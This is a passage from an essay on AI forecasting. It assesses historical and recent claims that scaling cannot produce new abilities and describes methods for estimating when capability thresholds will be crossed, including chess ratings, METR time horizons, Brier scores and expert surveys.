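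Hindsight also affects the choice of thresholds. If the threshold in chess had been beating David Levy, programs would have crossed it in 1989. If the threshold for speech had been booking a train by telephone, it would have been crossed years before human parity. If driving had to mean driving practically anywhere, as Musk promised, it would be listed in the table as a failure.

The answers in the table of explanations rely on the same hindsight. In 2018 a careful judge might have said that there was too little data on proteins. Only AlphaFold2's success two years later showed that biologists already had enough.

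## How sound are claims that scaling cannot produce a new ability?

In 2018, it would have sounded sensible to say that biologists had too little data to predict protein structures accurately. Critics of AI have made similar claims about its limits since the 1950s. Many still rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 comparison of AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon.

### The tree and the moon

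*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reviewed a decade of work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three, Dreyfus found quick success on simple tasks, then disappointment. Pattern recognition had brought no easy successes even at the start. Two leading researchers had defined progress as displacement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credited Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the first-step fallacy.

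The tree-climbing argument proves that early progress doesn't guarantee success. Each branch brings the climber closer to the moon, and height measures that progress accurately, but the tree ends far short of the moon. Cyc's growing count of assertions shows that real progress on a measure can also fall short of the goal. The argument doesn't prove that any given method will fall short, because early progress doesn't reveal whether the method can reach its goal.

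Dreyfus therefore needed separate evidence about AI's methods, and he took some of it from chess. A good player "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board before working through any moves. Dreyfus thought that no digital computer could do this and that the number of possible moves would therefore overwhelm chess programs. He concluded that the boundary was near. Two years later, a program called MacHack beat him at chess. Its successors eventually surpassed the world champion, mainly by working through more moves.

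Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked another of Dreyfus's claims, that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Papert objected that Dreyfus had treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think that none existed. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 ping-pong matches against people of mixed ability.

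Continued progress is still some evidence that a method won't stop improving before it reaches its goal. In an invented example, a forecaster starts with even odds that a method will stop short, and thinks that such a method has a one-in-five chance of stopping each time developers double the computing power. If the method keeps improving through ten doublings, the odds that it won't stop short rise to about nine to one, because a method that was going to stop short would have lasted that long only 11% of the time. The calculation works only if the improvement is towards the goal itself, so growth in the number of Cyc's assertions wouldn't have counted.

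### Four forms of limit claim

People who say that scaling can't produce an ability may mean very different things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Form | Typical claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved limit | No system of this class can solve this problem | A valid proof that covers the system in use | An error in the proof |
| Missing ingredient | The method lacks world knowledge, meaning or a causal model | Success comes only after someone adds the ingredient | Success comes without anyone adding it |
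| Running out | Returns are shrinking, or the data will soon be used up | Scores level off below the threshold despite more resources | More of the same carries the score past the threshold |
| Definition | Whatever the system does, it won't be real understanding | Agreement on the definition | No performance could |

### Proved limits

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the best-known proof of this kind, about the simplest neural networks. Suppose a light should come on when exactly one of two switches is on. A single-layer network gives the switches weights a and b, adds up the weights of those that are on, and lights the lamp if the total exceeds a cutoff t. It needs

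a > t,  b > t,  0 ≤ t  and  a + b ≤ t

The first two conditions give a + b > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. No amount of data or computing power can therefore make this network solve the problem. Adding a second layer solves it, because one unit can detect that at least one switch is on and another can detect that both are.

Minsky and Papert's proof was sound, but it didn't cover the networks that later succeeded. According to Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), they also expressed doubts about more complex networks, and those doubts turned out to be too pessimistic. A year earlier, Papert had criticised Dreyfus for going beyond his evidence in much the same way.

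Modern language models have a proved limit too, and it depends on whether they are allowed to write out their reasoning. One task that shows this is tracking where each of five cups ends up after a long list of rearrangements, such as "swap the first and third". A transformer that answers in one step passes the whole list through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the list is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved that such a model, with realistic limits on the precision of its arithmetic, can solve only problems that a shallow kind of circuit can solve. If complexity theorists are right about what those circuits can't do, every such model will fail once the list is long enough, and adding layers only raises the length at which it fails.

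The limit disappears if the same model writes down the position of the cups after each rearrangement, because it can then read its last line and do one easy operation at a time. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with enough written steps a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tasks of this type and found that shallow ones did far better when they wrote out the steps. The theorem shows that the right weights exist, not that training will find them. Even so, the one-step proof doesn't apply to a model that reasons in writing.

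Other proofs are too general to reveal much about language models in particular. In *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that no language model can answer every computable question correctly. Given any list of models, their method constructs a question for each model that it gets wrong. The method works against every computer program. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, it works against people too, and the limit can't show that machines will stay behind them.

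AI systems have now proved limits of this kind themselves. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant on the same day in November. It concerns the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers, which is the sum of all the products anyone can form by taking one number from each row and column. Anthropic's theorem gives the minimum size of a circuit that computes the permanent using only addition and multiplication. That size grows at least as fast as

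e^(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. Since n^k equals e^(k log n), this eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The theorem names the class of machines, the resource and the bound, which hardly any informal limit claim does.

### Missing ingredients

Bar-Hillel thought translation required world knowledge, and CASP's organisers thought predicting protein structures accurately required physics. This kind of argument against a method assumes both that the task requires such knowledge and that the method can't acquire it. If either assumption is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

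On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described pushing a table with an object on it, which makes the object move too. He believed that no text anywhere explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never going to learn about this". Within about a year, language models trained on text could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun was right that the task requires knowledge of the physical world, but wrong that text couldn't supply it. Given enough sentences about trays, trains and spilled drinks, a model can infer the rule even if no text states it.

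The example refutes the claim as LeCun put it, since those models were trained without pictures. It doesn't refute his broader view that a robot needs a model of the world learned from something richer than text, because answering a question about a table is much easier than clearing one.

LeCun also argued that models which write one token at a time were doomed, because a small chance of error at each token compounds. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time. This is the same arithmetic as for chains of steps, and it has the same weaknesses. A proof of 17 million lines would need an error rate of about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of being right without repairs. A model that can test its lines and rewrite the bad ones needs far less accuracy.

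The computer scientist Judea Pearl named a different missing ingredient, causal reasoning, in 2018. He told *Quanta Magazine* that the achievements of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) "amount to just curve fitting". It is a theorem that data on what happens together can't, in general, show what would happen if someone intervened. If ice-cream sales and drownings rise together, the figures alone don't show whether banning ice cream would prevent drownings. But text also contains the results of experiments and people's explanations of causes, so a model can learn causal facts from it without performing an experiment. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and it named the cause correctly 97% of the time. They also found signs that it had memorised some of the test data. The result shows that a model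 can recall causal knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that a model could work out a cause nobody had written about.

### Diminishing returns

Gary Marcus made the most quoted modern claim of a limit to scaling in a 2022 Nautilus essay, where he wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". He cited work from DeepMind and others on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He added that the measures that did improve smoothly, such as word prediction, didn't measure comprehension. He also reported that GPT-3, given a story in which someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, wrote that the drinker died.

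The essay makes several kinds of claims about limits. The claim that returns on reasoning are shrinking can be tested against later scores. Marcus also named a missing ingredient, the manipulation of symbols by fixed rules, as in algebra or ordinary software, and he wanted hybrids that combined it with neural networks. His demand for "genuine comprehension" becomes a matter of definition unless someone specifies a test for it.

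The part about reasoning has held up worst, given what models did in mathematics in 2026, while the part about trust has held up better because models still state falsehoods confidently. Marcus stood by the essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. That is a much higher threshold than reasoning better than GPT-3, and nobody can yet settle whether he is right about it.

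Claims that training data will run out are easier to check. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, on current trends, developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Even if that is right, the shortage would limit only one way of training. Reinforcement learning depends less on new text than on a way to check the model's attempts.

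In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a steeper failure. They tested models with and without reasoning on four kinds of puzzle, making each gradually harder. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning. Giving them the solution method for the Towers of Hanoi hardly helped.

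Alex Lawsen replied to the Apple paper within days, in a paper that listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them. A Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so the longest answers exceeded the models' output limits. Models solved the puzzle with 15 disks when asked for a short program that would print the moves. Lawsen later explained that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran the tests more carefully. Models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed, but they still stumbled at about eight Hanoi disks, even when they could work in stages.

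A small, constant error rate explains part of the remaining failure. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk puzzle without a mistake about 36% of the time, and the 32,767 moves of a 15-disk puzzle practically never. People would also do badly if they had to recite that many moves perfectly. The Apple team had found that models were unreliable on long tasks, and later that year Meyerson and colleagues showed that dividing up the work and voting on each move could overcome this. The models' shrinking effort on harder puzzles is better evidence of a real weakness, because a constant error rate doesn't explain it.

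### Chollet's moving test

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, addressed the problem of definitions by publishing a test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle in his ARC test shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after an unstated rule has changed them, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

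| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 76%, or 88% with 172 times the computing power |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
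| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, at launch | Leading models | below 1% |

Chollet had said that making language models larger wouldn't solve the ARC-AGI test, and for four years the scores supported his claim. Then a single new model, o3, solved most of it. o3 had been trained on some of the public puzzles, but earlier models could have been too. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and pointed out that nobody could have achieved it by spending more on GPT-4. The difference was that o3 had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

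Chollet then released harder tests, most recently a set of small games without instructions. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "shell game" in which sceptics shrug off each achievement and name another that would really impress them. The complaint is fair against people who switch tests without saying so. But Chollet had said before o3 that a second version was coming, and that passing the first wouldn't amount to general intelligence. Still, models went from about 3% to 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in less than a year, which shows that a low score at launch reveals little about how long a test will last.

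### Refuted or vindicated?

AI systems settled a series of famous mathematical problems in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how, in May, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife had worked on for as long as he had known her.

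On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n stays very close to what one would expect if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the proof is correct, after dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked it.

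Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls this amazing but sees no refutation. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. The proof also depended on Lean, which is a symbolic tool, and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built up over years. On this reading, success came from the sort of hybrid Marcus had been recommending, in a field where a machine can check every answer. He compares it to Deep Blue's win at chess, which didn't carry over to much else. (He also repeats that the proof runs to 250,000 pages. Alpöge later said this was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real figure as 60,000.)

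The opposite reading is just as natural. Claude is a deep neural network, a kind of system that was supposedly near its limits, and reasoning was one of the abilities on which scaling was said to have faltered. In the hybrids that Marcus praised in 2022, such as AlphaGo, engineers had built the search through possible moves into the system, whereas Lean is a separate tool that Claude uses. Mathematicians also use Lean, and we don't take that as evidence that human reasoning has reached its limits.

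Cases without the help can help us choose between the readings. Expert guidance doesn't seem to be essential in general. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta*'s report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Lean isn't always needed either. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, and only some of the October results had Lean certificates. But Aaronson notes that several AI results without certificates had to be retracted, while none with certificates were. This suggests that Lean mainly makes shorter proofs more reliable, though a proof of 17 million lines would be of little use without it.

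These cases count heavily against the claim that deep learning can't reason. They don't test the narrower claim that larger models trained only to predict text would have stalled, because all these systems also used reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Chollet made roughly that narrower claim and was right. Even so, anyone who heard him in mid-2024 and concluded that ARC would go unbeaten for years was wrong within six months. A claim about one method's limits can be true and still mislead a forecaster about when the ability will arrive.

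Dreyfus's own record is similarly mixed. He held that people don't use language or perceive things by following explicit rules. Neural networks learn from examples instead of written rules, which supports his criticism of the AI of his day. But he also held that language and perception would need machines unlike digital computers, and neural networks run on digital computers.

The same ambiguity weakens the most cited survey on the question. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 respondents, 76% of whom thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Some may have taken this phrase to mean larger text predictors, while others may have included reasoning models, which had been public for six months. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't contradict either group, since no proof amounts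 to general intelligence. The survey is decent evidence that most specialists expected AGI to require new ideas, but it is a poor guide to which abilities would require them.

Marcus and his critics disagree less than it seems about what happens next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Marcus also thinks testing made the difference. They differ on how much can be tested. Yudkowsky includes AI research, while Marcus thinks most of medicine, business and robotics can't be tested this way. People can investigate this disagreement one job at a time.

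### Claims that no performance could refute

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, which they defined as a relation between words and something outside language. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate one of two people chatting over it. When a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help. Today's language models give usable advice on such questions. This undermines the example but doesn't refute the definition, because Bender and Koller can say that a system can give good advice without meaning it.

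The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make a related argument about the Riemann hypothesis. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* holds that a proof must be something mathematicians can grasp and share, so that each can check it without trusting anyone else. Seventeen million lines of code don't meet that standard. Evidence could still count against this objection, since a model could in future write a proof that people understand. The objection also reflects what mathematicians want from a proof. But it doesn't make the hypothesis any less certain, and someone who needs only the result can use it now.

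A definition of this sort gives a forecaster no reason to expect a system to fail at anything, though it may matter a great deal in philosophy or ethics.

### The opposite error

People who say that scaling will be enough have a poor record too. In 1957 Simon predicted not only the chess championship but also that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Dreyfus also quotes Herbert Gelernter, who had written a geometry program. Gelernter said in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Machines did eventually do these things, but decades later than predicted and by quite different methods.

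In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Gary Marcus noted in 2022 that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since the prediction. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of that part and had spoken too broadly.

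In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a researcher at DeepMind, declared that "the game is over" and that what remained was a matter of scale. His list of remaining work included better memory and more kinds of input as well as bigger models, which makes the claim hard to test. In February 2025 OpenAI came close to a fair test of the simpler claim that scale alone is enough. It released GPT-4.5, its largest model to that date, which had no training in long reasoning. Scaling helped, as GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems in a mathematics competition, up from 9% for GPT-4o. Training in long reasoning helped far more, as o3-mini, a much cheaper model that had it, solved 87%.

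Optimists also have an argument that no result could refute. The two researchers whose definition of progress Dreyfus had mocked wrote in 1963 that nobody had ever shown an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their sentence as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have written it about turning lead into gold. The lack of proof that a goal is impossible isn't evidence that the current method will achieve it.

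### Questions to ask about a limit claim

- **Which system does the claim cover?** A limit on one-step answers may not apply to a model that reasons in writing, checks its work with tools or learns from its own attempts.
- **What is the easiest task that the system should still fail, and for how long?** LeCun's table was a good answer, because anyone could check it. "Genuine comprehension" isn't one until somebody proposes a test.
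- **Does the task really need the missing ingredient, and what stops the method from acquiring it?** A convincing answer to only one of these leaves the claim unsupported.
- **Would the same argument rule out something that machines or people already do?** The formula for compounding errors would have ruled out long correct answers that models were already writing.
- **Did the test allow success?** Apple's river crossings show why someone should check that the puzzles have solutions and that the answers fit.
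- **If success came with a new kind of training or a tool, would the person making the claim accept that as a refutation?** It is best to ask beforehand, since afterwards both sides can usually find a reading on which they were right.
- **What result would persuade the other side that scaling isn't enough?** Someone who expects scaling to succeed should be able to name a score, a date and an amount of computing power at which they would change their mind.

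## How should a forecaster estimate when a threshold will be crossed?

Someone who has named a score and a date at which they would change their mind has already done part of a forecaster's work. They still have to work out how fast the score is rising and why anything should change at that level. It helps to take the steps in this order:

1. State the threshold so precisely that two strangers would agree on whether a system had crossed it.
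2. Choose a metric that moves with the thing that matters and has several years of comparable results.
3. Extend the metric at several rates, taken from different stretches of the record.
4. Estimate the level at which the change will come, with a margin of error.
5. Allow for a stall, a change of method or a jump.
6. Only then forecast the effects in the world, which also depend on prices, laws, habits and rivals.

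Suppose a metric stands at M₀ today and rises by r a year, and the change comes at M*. The wait in years is

T = (M* − M₀) / r

An error of 100 points in M* moves the estimated date by 100/r years, however far away the date is. An error in the rate moves it more the further away it is. If the estimated rate is 20% too high, the forecast will be two months too early for a crossing one year away and 20 months too early for one ten years away.

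### Chess, as seen from 1990

Imagine that someone asks at the end of 1990 when a program on an ordinary computer will be stronger than any human player. The obvious metric is the top rating on the Swedish list, which had seven year-end figures by then: 1631, 1827, 1827, 1923, 1993, 2027 and 2138. Kasparov's highest rating, 2851, serves as the threshold, so the gap is 713 points. (He reached that rating only in 1999. In 1990 he stood at 2800, so the forecaster would have had to allow for some improvement by the champion, but programs were then gaining 51 points in about eight months.)

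| Stretch of the record used | Points a year | Program passes 2851 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest four years, 1984 to 1988 | 91 | late 1998 |
| First figure to last | 85 | mid-1999 |
| Best-fitting line | 75 | mid-2000 |
| Slowest four years, 1985 to 1989 | 50 | spring 2005 |

The top program actually passed 2851 in mid-2006. Even the slowest rate gives a date about a year too early, and the best-fitting line misses by six years, because progress slowed to about 48 points a year after 1990.

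The level of the ratings was uncertain too. The Swedish testers' chairman, quoted in ChessBase's *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, thought nobody would play enough games between programs and people to establish how well the list matched human ratings. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the testers lowered the whole list by about 70 points in 1989 and by another 100 in 2000, when the top programs looked too strong compared with people. The ratings a forecaster saw in 1990 may therefore have differed from the ones above. At 50 to 60 points a year, an error of 100 points moves the crossing by about two years. Adding that margin to the fastest and slowest rates gives a range from autumn 1997 to spring 2007, which just includes the real date.

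Even a range of nearly ten years would have been a better guide than the view Berliner's team held that same year, that deeper search alone would not produce a champion in the foreseeable future.

The straight line looks better with hindsight. A program that starts from 1631 at the end of 1984 and gains 50 to 60 points a year would reach 2851 in 20 to 24 years, between 2005 and 2009. The actual wait was about 21 and a half years. This is a fair test of the assumption of steady progress, but nobody in 1990 could have known that 50 to 60 points a year would be the right rate.

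Special hardware let Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, nine years before the ratings of home programs passed his. To predict when any computer would win a match against the champion, a forecaster should have followed machines such as Deep Thought, which were already far stronger than anything on the Swedish list. The wording in step 1 matters because "a computer beats the champion" and "anyone can buy a program that would" sound like nearly the same threshold but were crossed nine years apart.

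In step 5, the forecaster should also put some probability outside the range. AI Impacts found large, clear jumps in 32% of the trends it studied, and Nuño Sempere judged that 24% of the technologies he studied had shown a big one. Most of those histories are long, so the probability of a jump within any one decade can be lower. The forecaster should give a stall at least as much probability as a jump, given how long speech recognition stood still.

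### When nobody knows the level

The chess forecaster knew the required level to within about 100 points. For most of today's metrics, including METR's time horizon, that level is the largest unknown.

METR's chart received a major update in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported new results. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For a metric that doubles every D months, the wait from H₀ to H* is

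T = D × log₂(H* / H₀)

The table starts from 40 hours and compares the current pace with seven months, METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time.

| Horizon at which the change comes | Doublings needed | Wait if D is 3.6 months | Wait if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten working years | 9 | 32 months | 63 months |

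There are serious arguments for very different rows. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that people routinely divide up projects that take months, though they can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job. If AI agents could do the same, reliable success on 80-hour tasks might be enough for software projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. In that case the horizon needed would be several hundred hours, and it could be far longer for work that can't be divided.

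Errors in measuring the horizon matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in about four months. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, its estimates of recent horizons fell by up to 20%, or about five weeks of progress.

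The growth rate is also uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The latest doubling time is still equivalent to tenfold a year. Gains of the same multiple may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human completion times for 228 tasks with the tasks' difficulty for 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A trend line that passes through the easy stretch is weak evidence of how hard the next tenfold gain will be.

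Then there is the question of which tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and each order of magnitude is worth a year at the current pace. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. A constant gap of that size would delay a threshold in real work by about a year and a half, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. (The longer horizons come from converting scores on another index, so part of the gap may be an error in the conversion.)

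Work that requires judgement may need a different metric. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Anyone forecasting when AI will take over AI research has to estimate how much of that work resembles these tests and how much resembles coding.

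A forecaster using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, faces the same difficulty. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. At 14 points a year, models would reach that standard in about five months if it corresponds to 180 on the index, in nearly two years if it corresponds to 200, and in four years if it corresponds to 230.

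A forecaster could narrow that range by repeating Hong's test on each new model, but not by extending the index more carefully. After three or four rounds, the forecaster could plot the share of work that met the standard against the index and roughly project the trend.

### How to score a forecast

People usually score forecasts of yes-or-no events with the *Brier score*. If a forecaster gives event i a probability pᵢ, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over N events is

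B = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Random forecasts between 0 and 100% average 0.33, so a forecaster who knows nothing does better by saying 50% than by guessing.

The Brier score also depends on how predictable the events are. A forecaster who gives many events a 70% chance, and sees 70% of them happen, is perfectly calibrated but still averages 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). A score near 0.21 can therefore come from good judgement on hard questions or mediocre judgement on easy ones.

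### Brundage's 2017 forecasts

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published a set of forecasts with probabilities in January 2017 and scored them a year later. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22. That score includes a minor forecast he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21 on 11 forecasts.

Three of his eleven forecasts extended a graph of scores on Atari video games, and all three came true. Their average Brier score was 0.12, where lower is better. The other eight averaged almost 0.25, about what he would have scored by saying 50% each time. He had based several of those eight on the optimism of a few experts or on how fashionable a research area was. For example, he gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved within the year because one relevant expert was enthusiastic. All his misses overestimated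 progress, though some of his forecasts set no upper limit and so could only miss in that direction.

The Atari result is Brundage's best evidence for extrapolation, but it is weaker than it looks. Two of his three forecasts gave overlapping ranges for the same number, a median score relative to a human tester. The system that reached 434% used far more computing power than its predecessors, and the best system with resources comparable to theirs scored 223%, below both ranges. Brundage hadn't said whether extra computing power was allowed. If he had excluded it, all three forecasts would have failed, and the result would have counted against extrapolation.

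### What experts expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and 352 replied. Their answers implied that about nine would be feasible by early 2023. A count in February 2023 found that ten were, and the experts' forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.21 (lower is better). The score would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to take two-thirds of the time.

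Some of those judgements are disputable. The count treated a high-school history essay good enough for high marks as out of reach, but Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts essay writing as achieved in 2023. People also disagreed about whether a model whose training data included sorting programs should get credit for writing one. When the reviewer changed his mind about two milestones, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21, so the second decimal place means little.

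The distant milestones have turned out differently. The same experts gave AI a 10% chance of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by 2026, and an even chance by 2066. It did so by 2026. Events with a 10% chance do occur, but anyone who planned around 2066 was wrong by 40 years.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording, and the forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the experts expected and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% ranges. Respondents expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2027, although it had done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current year. Between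 the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, which is halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away.

Wording had an even larger effect. In a 2016 survey, researchers' middle estimate for when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2061. For every *occupation*, it was 2138. Since occupations are made of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for the probability by a given year. The team also asked 49 of the 2016 respondents again, and their combined date for machines that outdo people at everything moved from 2062 to 2076, though in so small a group the shift could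 be chance. The expected date of an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 in the earlier survey to 2034 in the new one. Such answers contain some information, but a single year from a survey needs an error margin of decades.

### Practised forecasters

People who forecast as a hobby or a profession might avoid these mistakes. Thousands of them compete on Metaculus, a website that scores their forecasts. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, in which the site's combined forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on average. On the 56 questions about AI, they still beat the rule, but by only 0.88 points, perhaps because those questions were harder.

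Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* examines whether progress in nine areas of AI surprised the community. Progress in programming and the game StarCraft did, progress in image generation partly did, and progress in protein folding, poker and a test of ambiguous pronouns did not. The other three areas were undecided. The essay cautions against reading much into the tally, since nobody had defined "surprise" in advance. The protein question opened too late to be a fair test, because AlphaFold's success was already visible, and the organisers of the pronoun contest cancelled it.

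In a cleaner test in 2021, Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks a year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was 6.9%. They expected about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. Compared with their forecasts, scores on MMLU also rose faster, while resistance to deliberately misleading images improved more slowly. The record on MATH came from a model that had trained on much more mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning and chose the most common answer from many attempts. Forecasters who extended the old scores had allowed too little for a change of method, much as AlQuraishi had with proteins.

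### Should forecasters extrapolate at all?

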